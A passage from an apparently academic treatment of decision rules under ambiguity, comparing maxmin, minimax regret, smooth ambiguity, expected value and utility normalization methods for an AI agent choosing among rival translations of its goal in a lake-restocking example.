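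People who dislike ambiguity would rather bet on red than on blue. Epstein thinks they would also rather bet on r than on b, for the same reason. But the model assumes that people maximise expected utility when they bet on which composition is right, so it cannot produce the usual pattern of ambiguity aversion for the second urn. Epstein adds that people have more reason to be ambiguity averse about the second urn than the first, because the set-up guarantees at least a one-in-nine chance of drawing blue but no minimum chance of drawing b.

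He then imagines 90 balls in the second urn, 30 of them marked r. The player later learns that at least 20 are marked b and at least 20 are marked g. Betting on blue now seems less ambiguous and should become more attractive. By symmetry, however, she gives r, b and g equal weights of one third both before and after the news. Since μ is the same, only a change in φ could explain the change in her preference. In that case φ is not a stable trait, so economists cannot measure it in one setting and use it in another.

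Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's states leave out the information on which his experiment depends. They define a state as a pair of draws, one from each urn, and put the weights on the possible compositions of the second urn. A concave φ then produces ambiguity aversion for both urns, and more for the second. News about the numbers of b and g rules out some compositions, which changes μ but not φ. Epstein had anticipated this reply, and objects that no behaviour could refute the assumption about bets on models if modellers can always enlarge the set of states. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the assumption is testable when both urns physically exist, and that the states must describe whatever information the decision maker has.

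The reply works for urns, but it creates a difficulty for translated goals. Suppose the agent has two reasonable ways to weight A, B and C: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Following the reply, it would treat the translations as states and the two weightings as models, and average the values within each weighting before applying φ. Full restocking has an average value of 5.2 under the first weighting and 0.7 under the second. Both averages are positive and rise with x, so the agent restocks the whole lake however large a is. If it instead applies φ to each translation's value, as in the rest of this section, a large a keeps it from restocking the whole lake. The theory doesn't settle whether a designer should make the agent cautious about its weights, as the first method does, or about its goal, as the second does.

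The same choice arises in another of Epstein's cases, where someone tells the player that her weights are the true chances. He argues that the model would have her stay cautious although no ambiguity remains, which would be a mistake in handling ordinary probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that μ would then put all its weight on one composition, and she would maximise expected utility. If the designers had chosen the lake agent's goal by rolling a fair die, an agent built on this answer would restock everything.

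Epstein's second experiment has two urns filled independently with red and blue balls in unknown proportions. He thinks someone who dislikes ambiguity would gain nothing by dividing a bet on red between the two urns, because neither bet offsets the other. Klibanoff and colleagues disagree, and compare dividing the bet to spreading money over unrelated risks. With a strictly concave φ the player prefers to divide the bet, while under maxmin or alpha-maxmin she is indifferent. Klibanoff and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Robin Cubitt, Gijs van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found some evidence for their view. If an agent has two similar projects with unrelated ambiguities, and resources for only one, it has a reason to do half of each, since it is unlikely to be wrong about both.

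### Whether choices reveal the weights

Epstein also notes that ordinary choices do not always determine μ and φ. If φ is linear, two sets of weights lead to the same choices whenever they give the same weighted average of the models. Klibanoff and colleagues get unique weights by also observing bets on which model is right, but such bets are hard to settle. They suggest betting instead on events that people can check, such as which expert turns out to be the best informed. For a translation, the event might be what the designers would answer if asked.

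Denti and Pomatto derive the rule without these extra bets, using only preferences over ordinary options. They assume a decision maker who believes that enough data would reveal the true probability model, and show that her choices then determine the parameters uniquely. That belief is reasonable for the bias of a coin but false for the two rooms, which look alike, so their result cannot be used to infer an agent's weights on the rooms from its behaviour. As with alpha, this matters only if the designer did not set the weights herself, for example because the agent learned them.

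*Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) covers a more general model, in which both the weights and φ may vary with how well off the decision maker is. It examines when an observer can tell a change in the weights from a change in φ, and treats the general case as a separate identification problem.

### Choosing a

A designer could take the value of a from experiments on people, as some financial economists do, but this requires φ to be stable, which Epstein disputes. The agent's values must also be in the same units as those in the experiments. If every value for the lake doubles, the agent restocks half as much unless a is halved too. Doubling the values doesn't change the choice under expected value, maxmin, minimax regret or alpha-maxmin.

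It may be easier to start from the losses that the designer would accept. If the agent prefers an option to inaction, the average of e^(−aU) must be below 1. The term for a translation with weight μ and a loss of L is μe^(aL), which must therefore also be below 1, so

L < ln(1/μ) / a.

This limit holds however large the gains are under other translations. If a is 0.1, the agent never risks a loss above 11 under a translation with a weight of one third, or above 46 under one with a weight of 1 per cent. A designer who knows the largest loss they would tolerate at a given weight can solve for a.

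The limit applies to all of the agent's actions combined, so the amount of caution depends on how the designers divide the work. One agent with an a of 0.1, in charge of 300 lakes that share the same ambiguity, restocks the equivalent of only 0.79 of a lake in total. If 300 separate agents had the same a and one lake each, together they would restock the equivalent of 238 lakes.

A different φ avoids this. If a lake is worth 10 under every translation before the project, and φ is the logarithm of its value afterwards, the agent restocks about 82 per cent of the lake. It restocks the same proportion of 300 lakes worth 3,000 in total. With a logarithm, the agent becomes less cautious as the total value rises, so the designer has to specify the lake's initial value.

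### Other ways to combine weights with caution

The smooth rule assumes that the agent judges an option by its average result within each model. A designer who worries about disasters may prefer expected shortfall, the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, which banks use to measure market risk. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) shows that as the decision maker becomes less sure which model is right, the average of expected shortfalls across models moves in the opposite direction from the one that ambiguity aversion requires.

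Their alternative turns the weights and a level of caution into a set of distributions, and the decision maker judges each option by its worst case in that set. More caution gives a larger set, and learning shrinks it. In a simple version for the lake, the set could contain every weighting that gives no translation more than m times its original weight. The agent would then restock the whole lake if m is below 10/7 and none of it if m is above that. This rule keeps the weights but brings back the all-or-nothing choices of maxmin.

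A more general approach also allows that every model may be wrong. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, takes a criterion that Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Marinacci derived from axioms and applies it to games. The decision maker tests each of her models against nearby alternatives, with a penalty that grows with their distance from the model, and combines the results. Maxmin and smooth ambiguity are special cases. An agent with three translations of "health" might have missed the right one, and the smooth rule on its own does not protect against that, because it gives no weight to translations outside the set.

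## Whether the agent should put probabilities on translations

The smooth rule and expected value need a weight for each translation, while maxmin, minimax regret and alpha-maxmin do not. Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty by probabilities, think an agent should always have such weights and choose the option with the highest average value. With equal weights on A, B and C, this agent does all the restocking.

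Bayesians can be cautious too, but they put the caution in the utilities. If the designers think damage to the native plants is worse than a loss of 5, they should enter a larger loss. An agent with equal weights will leave the lake alone once that loss exceeds 14. On this view, a rule that gives the worst translation extra importance counts the same harm twice.

### What a maxmin agent would have to believe

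Some Bayesians criticise maxmin by pointing to what an agent that maximises expected value would have to believe to make the same choices. It would have to believe that an adversary sees what it does and then makes the least favourable translation the correct one. The lake agent would expect "health" to mean native plants if it adds fish, and to mean fish if it removes them. But what the old goal meant does not depend on what the agent does now, and the agent would go on believing in the adversary however often things turned out well.

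A tennis match shows how odd the belief can be. Suppose one of two players wins 99 per cent of their matches, but the agent doesn't know which one. A bookmaker lets the agent bet on either player, with a profit of 2 dollars per dollar staked if that player wins. A Bayesian agent that thinks each player is equally likely to be the better one expects to gain 50 cents per dollar. A maxmin agent refuses to back either player, because its worst expected result is a loss of 97 cents per dollar. If the agent can commit to the result of a coin toss, however, it could choose the player that way and expect to gain 50 cents per dollar whichever player is better, which weakens the example as an objection to maxmin.

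The same choices would also make sense if every translation were right in some part of reality and the agent cared only about the part where its choice did worst. This is less strange for goals than for tennis, because designers who cannot say whether they meant fish, clear water or plants may want a tolerable result for all three. But a tolerable result for all three requires much less than maxmin does. Under maxmin, the agent gives up even the largest gain in fish to avoid the slightest harm to the plants.

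Maxmin also gives no protection against ordinary risk. Suppose an untested treatment has a 1 per cent chance of a benefit of 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of damage worth 10, whichever translation is right. Its expected value is +0.1 under each translation, so a maxmin agent accepts it, although the likely damage is twice what restocking would do under C. A Bayesian agent would accept it too, but the maxmin agent combines this boldness about risk with extreme caution about translations. Its defenders therefore have to explain why it should treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Their best answer is that the agent can get the 1 per cent figure from its world model but has no source for a weight on C.

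### Offers that cancel out

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities. He imagines two bets on a proposition H. The first loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. A person knows that she will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and her opinion of H does not change. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars, so refusing both is a mistake whatever she thinks of H. Someone with an exact probability never refuses both, because she turns down the first bet only if her probability for H is at least 60 per cent, and the second only if it is at most 40. But if her probability is spread over everything from 10 to 80 per cent, she might regard each bet as optional and refuse both.

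The lake example can be set up in the same way. Someone offers the agent 2 to restock the lake, and then 2 to remove the same quantity of fish, which reverses all the effects of restocking.

| Offers accepted | Value under A | Value under B | Value under C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restocking only | 12 | 6 | −3 |
| Removal only | −8 | −2 | 7 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maxmin agent refuses each offer when it comes alone. An expected-value agent with equal weights accepts only the restocking, which is worth 5 on average. An expected-value agent with any other weights also accepts at least one offer. If m is the average value of restocking without payment, the two offers are worth m + 2 and 2 − m. These sum to 4, so they cannot both be negative.

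Elga at first listed maxmin among the rules that allow someone to refuse both bets. He withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), because a maxmin agent that looks ahead accepts both. In the lake version, the agent can see that if it accepts the first offer, it will also accept the second, because doing so raises its worst result from −3 to 4. If it refuses the first, it will refuse the second too and end up with 0. It therefore accepts the first. But if the agent doesn't know that the second offer is coming, it refuses both and forgoes a certain gain of 4. An agent with fixed weights needs no foresight to avoid this.

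Elga also rejects rules that turn a range of probabilities into a single figure. Under the midpoint rule, someone whose probability for H runs from 10 to 80 per cent would pay exactly 45 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if H is true. Alpha-maxmin gives the same price when alpha is 1/2. Elga finds it strange that evidence too vague to support an exact probability should support an exact price. One could raise the same objection to minimax regret, under which an ignorant agent does exactly two thirds of the restocking. But designers can adopt an exact rule because they like its results, without claiming that it expresses an exact belief.

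Other philosophers reject Elga's conclusion. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not made his case.

### Paying not to know

Elga concluded that a maxmin agent does not refuse both bets, but he noted that such an agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show how this happens in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of their 2009 paper *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. An urn holds 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow in an unknown mix. A player wins 10 if the ball drawn is yellow, and she may add either red or black as a second winning colour. Adding red makes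 her chance of winning exactly 2/3, while adding black could make it as low as 1/3, so under maxmin she plans to add red.

Suppose she learns that the ball is not yellow before she has to choose. If she updates every distribution in her set, the probability of black lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of red between 0 and 2/3. Maxmin now favours black, so she abandons her plan. This switch lowers her worst expected winnings, as judged in advance, from 6.67 to 3.33. If she foresees it, she will pay up to 3.33 not to be told. If she doesn't, she may pay a small fee to be able to bet on red and then bet on black, which required no fee.

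She could avoid the switch by sticking to her original plan, but then money she has already spent can affect her choice. Suppose the prize for yellow is now an optional extra. At a price of 3 she buys it and plans to choose red, but at a price of 4 she doesn't buy it and plans to choose black. In both cases she later learns that the ball is not yellow and faces the same choice between red and black, yet she chooses differently. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a habit that serves them well when someone else can rig the odds. A Bayesian can also be wary in such cases. If someone has already looked at a tossed coin, their offer to bet on heads is evidence about how it landed.

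Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize maxmin, smooth ambiguity and similar theories, but expressly leave minimax regret aside. The strict form of maxmin used for the lake also avoids the problem of giving something up to stay ignorant. The player changes her mind because she knows that the probability of black is 1/3, which limits the weights she considers. An agent that allows every possible weighting judges a plan by its lowest value under any translation. If it learns that some translations are wrong and then improves the worst result among the rest, the plan's overall minimum cannot fall, so the agent has no reason to avoid such news. Designers who cap the weight on C to make the agent less timid may remove this protection.

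### Weights that observation cannot correct

The case against weights starts from a gap that Bayesians acknowledge. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, concede that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. This often matters little, because evidence corrects a bad start. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will usually come to agree after enough tosses. By Bayes' rule, the relative weight of two translations after some data is

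P(C | data) / P(A | data) = [P(C) / P(A)] × [P(data | C) / P(data | A)].

The last ratio measures how much better C predicted the data than A did. Translations specify which states are good, and they all share the same new world model, so they predict the same fish counts and water samples. The ratio is therefore always 1, and these data never change the relative weights. Only evidence about what the goal meant, such as an answer from the designers, could do that.

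The agent's choice can therefore depend permanently on its initial weights, however long it observes the lake. If C has weight c and A and B share the rest equally, the full project is worth 7 − 12c on average, which is positive only when c is below 7/12, the threshold found earlier. An agent that starts with a weight of 0.55 on C restocks the whole lake, and one that starts with 0.60 never restocks any of it.

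When c is 0.60, restocking is only 0.2 worse than inaction on average, so a Bayesian might answer that the choice hardly matters so close to the threshold. But that difference depends on the weight of 0.60, which is in doubt. If A is the right translation, the agent forfeits 10.

The agent could give every translation equal weight to avoid favouring any of them, but the weights would then depend on how it counts translations, as in the earlier example of splitting C into three. Equal weights are easier to defend for the two rooms, which are symmetrical, but they don't help the agent choose between them, because every division of its time is worth 1/2 on average. If the weight on one room is even slightly above 1/2, the agent spends all its time in that room.

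Elga's thesis is compatible with arbitrary weights. He says that a rational agent must have exact probabilities, but allows that the same evidence may permit several different sets of them. On this view, the designers of the lake agent may choose 0.55 or 0.60, but they must choose an exact number. Choosing between weights and the other rules is partly choosing where to be arbitrary, because a designer who dislikes picking c may have to pick alpha instead, or decide how much a missed gain matters compared with a loss.

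### Whether every sensible rule has hidden weights

Bayesians also argue that nobody can really avoid weights. An option is dominated if another is at least as good under every translation and better under at least one. A sensible agent should not choose a dominated option when it can have the better one. The simplest form of the complete class theorem, which goes back to Wald's work in statistics, implies that if the agent can mix its options freely, every undominated option has the highest expected value for some set of weights.

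To see why, we can plot each option as a point with one coordinate for its value under each translation. Because the agent can mix options, the available points form a convex set, which contains the whole line between any two of its points. If an option is undominated, no available point is better in every coordinate. A flat surface through the option's point then separates the available points from the points that would be better under every translation. The tilt of this surface gives nonnegative weights for which no available option has a higher weighted average than this one.

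The lake with shore planting shows what the theorem does and does not establish. Inaction is now dominated, because doing both projects in full is worth 8, 3 and 1. Every option that completes at least one of the two projects is undominated, and the rules choose different options from among these.

| Rule | Restocking | Planting | Weights on A, B and C that make this choice best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
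| Maxmin | 7/9 | All | 0, 5/9, 4/9 |
| Minimax regret | 4/5 | All | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |
| Alpha-maxmin, alpha below 1/4 | All | None | 1, 0, 0 |
| Expected value, equal weights | All | All | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The weights in the first two rows make every amount of restocking equally good, as long as the agent does all the planting. They are consistent with the choice of 7/9 or 4/5 but don't explain it, because the agent gets those shares from its rule and an observer can work out suitable weights only afterwards.

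These hidden weights can also change from one decision to the next. Suppose a maxmin agent refuses an offer of 2 to restock the lake and, on a separate occasion, refuses an offer of 2 to remove fish. The first refusal maximises expected value only if the average value of restocking is −2 or less, and the second only if it is +2 or more, so no single set of weights fits both. Defenders of expected value argue that the agent should fix its weights in advance, because the two refusals together forgo a guaranteed gain. Their opponents reply that the theorem doesn't determine which weights to fix. They add that an agent can avoid dominated results by applying its rule to a whole plan instead of to one offer at a time, which is true for offers the agent can foresee.

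### When no rule is dominated

Avoiding domination is an even weaker test when data cannot settle which option is better. No rule is dominated in the policy maker's problem that Montiel Olea and colleagues study. Their Theorem 1 assumes that, over some range of data distributions, each distribution is compatible with both a policy that helps and one that harms.

The proof is by contradiction. If a rule d′ dominates a rule d, then for any data distribution in the range, d′ must assign the policy to at least as large an average share of people as d does when the policy helps, and to at most as large a share when it harms. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so the two rules' average shares must be equal. Normally distributed data have a property called completeness, which means that two rules can have the same average under all these distributions only if they agree on practically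 every possible set of data. So d′ is the same rule as d and cannot dominate it.

In ordinary statistical problems, where the data are a noisy measurement of the policy's benefit itself, a 1956 theorem by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin shows that every rule is dominated unless it adopts the policy exactly when the measurement exceeds some cutoff. But when the data leave the sign of the benefit open, even a rule that adopts the policy only when the results look bad is undominated.

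The theorem depends on the kind of noise. Suppose the error in the data is never larger than 1, and the true benefit is always within 1 of the quantity that the data measure. A reading above 2 then proves that the policy helps, and a reading below −2 proves that it harms. A policy maker who always tosses a coin would do better to follow the data in those cases, so always tossing a coin is dominated. Montiel Olea and colleagues also offer a more hopeful interpretation, that each method in the literature does well compared with the others in some possible states.

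For restocking alone, no plan dominates another, and showing this requires no theorem about noise. Fish counts and water samples have the same distribution under A as under C. If one plan leads to more restocking on average than another, it is better under A and worse under C. If the averages are equal, the two plans are equally good under every translation. A dominance test therefore cannot distinguish between maxmin, minimax regret, alpha-maxmin, smooth ambiguity and expected value.

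### Refusing to rank

An agent could also decline to rank options when its translations disagree. Truman Bewley proposed a rule of this kind in work published in 2002, which Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, describe as follows. The decision maker has a set P of probability distributions and ranks f at least as high as g if and only if

min_{p ∈ P} {E_p[u(f)] − E_p[u(g)]} ≥ 0.

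The agent ranks f at least as high as g only if f does at least as well as g under every distribution in the set. This unanimity rule is transitive but leaves many pairs unranked. If the lake agent considers every possible weighting of A, B and C, it cannot rank any two shares of the restocking.

Nakamura and Yanagita also describe the opposite rule, under which f ranks at least as high as g if at least one distribution in the set supports that ranking. This rule compares every pair but is not transitive. Suppose a minor repair is worth 1 under every translation. Inaction ranks at least as high as restocking, because of C, and restocking ranks at least as high as the repair, because of A. But inaction ranks below the repair, because the repair is better under every translation.

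Maximality turns the unanimity rule into a rule for choosing. It permits any option unless some other option is better under every weighting the agent considers. For restocking alone, it permits every share from 0 to 1, so the agent needs another way to choose among them. If the agent does nothing unless an alternative is better under every weighting, it leaves the lake alone, as it would under maxmin. If it picks at random, it could choose any share.

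Maximality also ignores most of the agent's opinions about the weights. Suppose A and B have equal weight and the agent thinks C's weight could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. The average value of restocking then falls from +4.6 to −0.2 as C's weight rises, and it is positive over about 96 per cent of the range. Maximality still permits inaction, because the value is negative over the last 4 per cent. A defender can reply that measuring the range treats each part as equally likely, which is the sort of judgement the agent was unable to make.

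If the agent applies maximality to one offer at a time, it may also refuse both the payment for restocking and the payment for removing fish, even when it knows it will be offered both. Elga considers this absurd, but reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi accepted the same consequence of his own rule.

Critics of worst-case rules claim more broadly that an agent which insists on good results in every case will never act. The claim has some force, because good results in every case become harder to achieve as the translation set grows. If each translation had an independent 1 in 10 chance of counting a project as harmful, the project would have about a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 translations and a 0.5 per cent chance of passing 50. With a long list, a maxmin agent with a neutral alternative would hardly ever act, while under maximality it could do almost anything. But the earlier cases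 of shore planting and the deteriorating lake showed that paralysis is not inevitable.

The same dispute arises over whether people who want to help the world impartially have reason to prefer any action to any other when they cannot foresee most of the consequences. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that summarises Elga's paper under its original title, uses his argument to dismiss the worry that they have no such reason. Defenders of imprecise probabilities answer that if nearly every action is permissible, this may reflect how little people know about which action is best. But this answer leaves open which of the permissible actions an agent that has to act should choose.

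## Whether rival translations can be measured on one scale

If an agent ranks one option above another only when every translation agrees, it never has to weigh a gain under one translation against a loss under another. The rules that also choose between options when the translations disagree all have to make that comparison, so they need a common scale.

A utility function has no natural zero or unit. An agent that maximises its average makes the same choices if the designer adds a constant to every figure or multiplies them all by a positive number, much as the same temperature can read 20 degrees Celsius or 68 Fahrenheit. With several translations, each could have its own shift z_t and its own factor k_t, so that U_t becomes

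k_t · U_t + z_t, with k_t above 0.

Such changes don't affect what the agent should do if t is the right translation, but they may affect what the agent does while it is unsure which translation is right.

### What each rule needs

Minimax regret needs a common unit but no common zero, because regret is the difference between two scores under the same translation, and taking that difference removes the shift z_t but not the scale factor k_t. The same is true of expected value. The shifts add the same amount, Σ μ_t z_t, to every option's average, so they don't change the ranking. Doubling k_t, however, has the same effect as doubling that translation's weight relative to the others, so a weight of one third on C means little until someone has chosen C's unit.

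Maxmin and alpha-maxmin compare the values themselves, so both z_t and k_t can change which translation is worst or best for an option. Smooth ambiguity also needs a common zero and unit. With the exponential φ, each term of the score becomes

μ_t · e^(−a(k_t U_t + z_t)) = (μ_t · e^(−a z_t)) · e^(−a k_t U_t),

so a shift of z_t acts like a change in the translation's weight. If a is 0.1, adding 10 to every value under C cuts C's weight, relative to the others, to 37 per cent of what it was.

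A logarithmic φ is an exception. Since ln(k_t U_t) = ln k_t + ln U_t, changing a translation's unit adds the same constant to every option's score and leaves their ranking unchanged. But each translation needs a meaningful zero, such as a lake with no value at all, and every value must be above it.

Welfare economists worked out similar requirements for a planner who ranks social policies by people's utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, compare ranking by total utility with leximin, a version of maxmin that breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person. Both rules satisfy the same conditions of fairness and efficiency, but they use different information. The ranking by total utility stays the same if each person's zero point is shifted separately, while leximin requires comparing who is worse off than whom. Blackorby,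 Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, explain why ranking by total utility doesn't require that comparison. If one person gains more from a change than another loses, the total rises, however well off either was to begin with.

The result carries over easily to translations, partly because it began as a theorem about uncertainty. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapted their theorem on totals from John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), an axiomatic study of rules for choosing under uncertainty.

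They also prove that a common zero with separate units is no better than no comparison if the planner may still shift everyone's zero together. Suppose we add 1 to every figure for the lake, double the figures under C, subtract 1 from every figure, and then halve those under C. The figures under A and B end up unchanged, but those under C are 1/2 higher. Shifting all the zeros together and changing one unit has therefore moved one zero relative to the others. To prevent this, something has to fix the zero, as inaction does in the lake example.

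### Two changes to the lake's figures

Multiplying the values under A by ten makes the full project worth 100 instead of 10. Under minimax regret, the share rises from 2/3 to 100/105, or about 0.95, and the threshold for alpha moves by the same amount. The maxmin agent still does nothing, because restocking is worse than inaction under C in any units.

If we restore A and add 10 to the value of every option under C, inaction is worth 10 there and full restocking is worth 5, so restocking is still 5 worse than inaction. But B now gives the lowest value for every share x above 0. The project is worth 4x under B, so the maxmin agent restocks the whole lake.

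| Rule | Original figures | A multiplied by ten | 10 added under C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxmin: share restocked | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimax regret: share restocked | 2/3 | 0.95 | 2/3 |
| Alpha-maxmin: restocks everything if alpha is | below 2/3 | below 0.95 | anything above 0 |
| Smooth ambiguity, equal weights, a = 0.1: share restocked | 0.79 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Expected value: restocks everything if C's weight is | below 0.58 | below 0.91 | below 0.58 |

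The smooth-ambiguity agent restocks less when A's figures go up, because a smaller share now brings φ close to its ceiling under A.

Smaller shifts give the maxmin agent intermediate shares. If the designer adds z to the values under C, with z between 0 and 9, the two lowest values are 4x and z − 5x. The agent chooses the x that makes these equal, which is z/9, so the designer could produce any share by choosing a zero point for C.

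The stable lake is also a special case in that maxmin's choice there does not depend on the units. In the two-room case, if the unit for room a is three times as large, spending a share x of the time in room a is worth 3x under one translation, and spending the rest in room b is worth 1 − x under the other. The agent then spends only a quarter of its time in room a, because that is enough to make the two values equal.

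### The scale inherited from the old goal

The old utility function may already set these zeros and units. De Blanc imagines a programmer who writes a utility function for one model she understands. Software then translates it into all the other models before anyone turns the agent on. Every translation averages the same old utilities u, using its own map's probabilities. If the programmer replaces u with ku + z, every translation changes by the same k and z, because the probabilities for each new state add up to 1. The translations therefore share a zero and a unit, which is enough for all five rules.

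The lake's values of 10, 4 and −5 were stipulated, but an old model could have supplied them. Suppose the model scored the lake's health from 0 to 100, and the lake stood at 50. Restocking raises the fish to the level that used to go with a score of 60, raises the water's clarity to the level for 54, and lowers the plants to the level for 45. Translating each variable back into the old score and subtracting 50 gives the original three values. The translations agree about every state in which fish, water and plants moved together, and any two such states with different scores are enough to fix a zero and a unit.

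The old score would also show whether inaction has the same value under every translation. If the plants are now at a level that used to score 60, while the fish and the water are at levels that scored 50, the values under C are 10 higher than the others, which is the second change in the table. The maxmin agent then has a reason to restock, because the plants are better off than the fish and the water and can absorb some loss.

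This no longer helps when the new model contains states with no counterpart in the old one. For example, restocking might produce far more fish than the lake ever had. The map must match that state to old ones, so its utility cannot exceed 100, even if the goal really was fish and more of them would be better. De Blanc also suggests specifying utilities for only some states of a single model and letting the agent generalise to the rest. But two generalisations that agree about every lake the designers had in mind might give the new state utilities of 101 and 1,000. They would still share a scale, but under minimax regret the larger figure could dominate the decision.

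Maps that blur states cause a subtler problem, because they can shrink the difference in value between options. Suppose the old and new models of two rooms, a and b, match less neatly than before. One translation sends a to the good old room and b to the bad one, with values of 1 and 0. The other sends b to the good room with probability 0.6 and a with probability 0.4. The choice of room now matters five times as much under the first translation, since the values differ by 1 rather than 0.2. Under minimax regret, the agent spends 5/6 of its time in a, which makes its regret 1/6 under either translation. If the 0.6 is a well-founded probability, the second translation should have less influence. If it results from a poor fit between the models, the agent is neglecting that translation only because its map is vague.

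Translations that agree only in some cases can also fail to settle the scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism by the sum. If she assumes they agree about worlds with one inhabitant, the total view has far larger stakes in a world of billions and nearly always prevails. If she assumes they agree about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, the average view nearly always prevails. The lake agent would have a similar problem if fish and plants had moved together at one rate in wet years and at another in dry ones.

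### Equal ranges and proportional regret

When the old goal supplies no scale, the agent can construct one. The simplest method is to assign 0 to the worst available option and 1 to the best under each translation.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, builds this into the measure of regret. His starting point is that an agent's best plan stays the same if its reward function is ten times as large, yet its regret grows tenfold. He defines proportional regret as the share of the attainable value that a plan loses. For an option a under translation t, this is

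PR_t(a) = [max_b U_t(b) − U_t(a)] / [max_b U_t(b) − min_b U_t(b)],

or 0 if all options are equally good. A shift z_t cancels within each bracket, and a factor k_t multiplies both brackets and so cancels from the fraction. The result always lies between 0, for the best option, and 1, for the worst. Turner also proves that reversing a goal turns a proportional regret of p into 1 − p.

For the lake, proportional regret is 1 − x under both A and B, and x under C. An agent that minimises the largest of these restocks half the lake and loses half the attainable value under every translation (5 out of 10 under A, 2 out of 4 under B and 2.5 out of 5 under C). No choice lowers the largest proportional loss below a half, because C reverses the ranking under A. An agent using ordinary minimax regret loses a third of the attainable value if A or B is right and two thirds if C is right.

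With equal ranges, maxmin and minimax regret also become the same rule. The best value is 1 under every translation, so an option's regret is always 1 minus its value, and it no longer matters whether the agent tries to avoid bad outcomes or large shortfalls. An expected-value agent would still restock the whole lake unless C had at least half of the weight.

The drawback is that the agent ignores how much is at stake. It would restock half the lake whether the full project were worth −0.01 or −500 under C. In the second case it could lose 250 for a possible gain of 5. A designer who equalises the ranges discards any idea they have of the relative stakes.

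The scale also depends on the worst option, which the agent would never choose. Suppose the agent could pour in a poison that kills the fish and clouds the water but spares the plants. The poison is worth −90 under A, −36 under B and 0 under C. The ranges under A and B grow to 100 and 40, so forgoing the restocking now loses only a tenth of the range under each. The agent therefore cuts the restocking's share from 1/2 to 1/11. Ordinary minimax regret is also menu-dependent, but the poison would not affect it, because the poison is never strictly the best option. Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises the related worry that basing a scale on the worst outcome may leave an agent open to extortion.

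The agent could keep the worst option from affecting the scale by dividing regret by the best value alone. In *Relative Minimax*, Terlizzese gives axioms for such a rule, which computer scientists call the competitive ratio, and praises it for having no units. Turner objects that it depends on the zero point. If the lake starts with a value of 10 under every translation, the agent restocks half of it, as it did when it measured regret in logarithms. If the starting value is 100, the agent restocks about 65 per cent. With the original zero, the best value under C is 0, so the ratio is undefined.

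### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a good scale should give theories "equal say", meaning equal influence for equal weight, and they argue that giving theories equal ranges does not achieve this. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one, so Sophie may not lie, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001 per cent.

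Giving the theories equal ranges is a problem because the absolutist theory puts almost every option at one end of its range or the other, while the utilitarian theory puts most options near the middle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the variance of each theory's values across options instead. They represent each theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives the options. A theory that is indifferent between all options lies on a diagonal line and has no influence on the choice. If a theory's distance from that line measures its influence, theories with equal influence have equal standard deviations, and therefore equal variances.

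This argument relies on ordinary straight-line distance. They acknowledge that the same argument would lead to equal ranges if only the largest coordinate difference counted. In their other argument, they imagine adding a tiny weight to each theory and ask how much the resulting decisions improve by that theory's own standard. Under certain assumptions about ignorance, the improvement is the same for all theories only if their variances are equal. Based on both arguments, they tentatively favour variance.

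For the lake alone, the two methods agree. Values under all three translations are proportional to x, so their standard deviations are in the same ratio as their ranges, and minimax regret again gives a share of 1/2. The methods disagree when the translations spread values out differently. Suppose the agent has ten options, and the first translation values one of them at 1 and nine at 0, while the second values five at 1 and five at 0. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. With equal variances, the difference between a good and a bad option counts 5/3 as much under the first translation as under the second, whereas with equal ranges it counts the same under both.

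Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, objects that variance depends on how the agent lists the options. If it lists the single good option ten times, under slightly different descriptions, the 5/3 falls to about 0.9, while the ranges stay the same.

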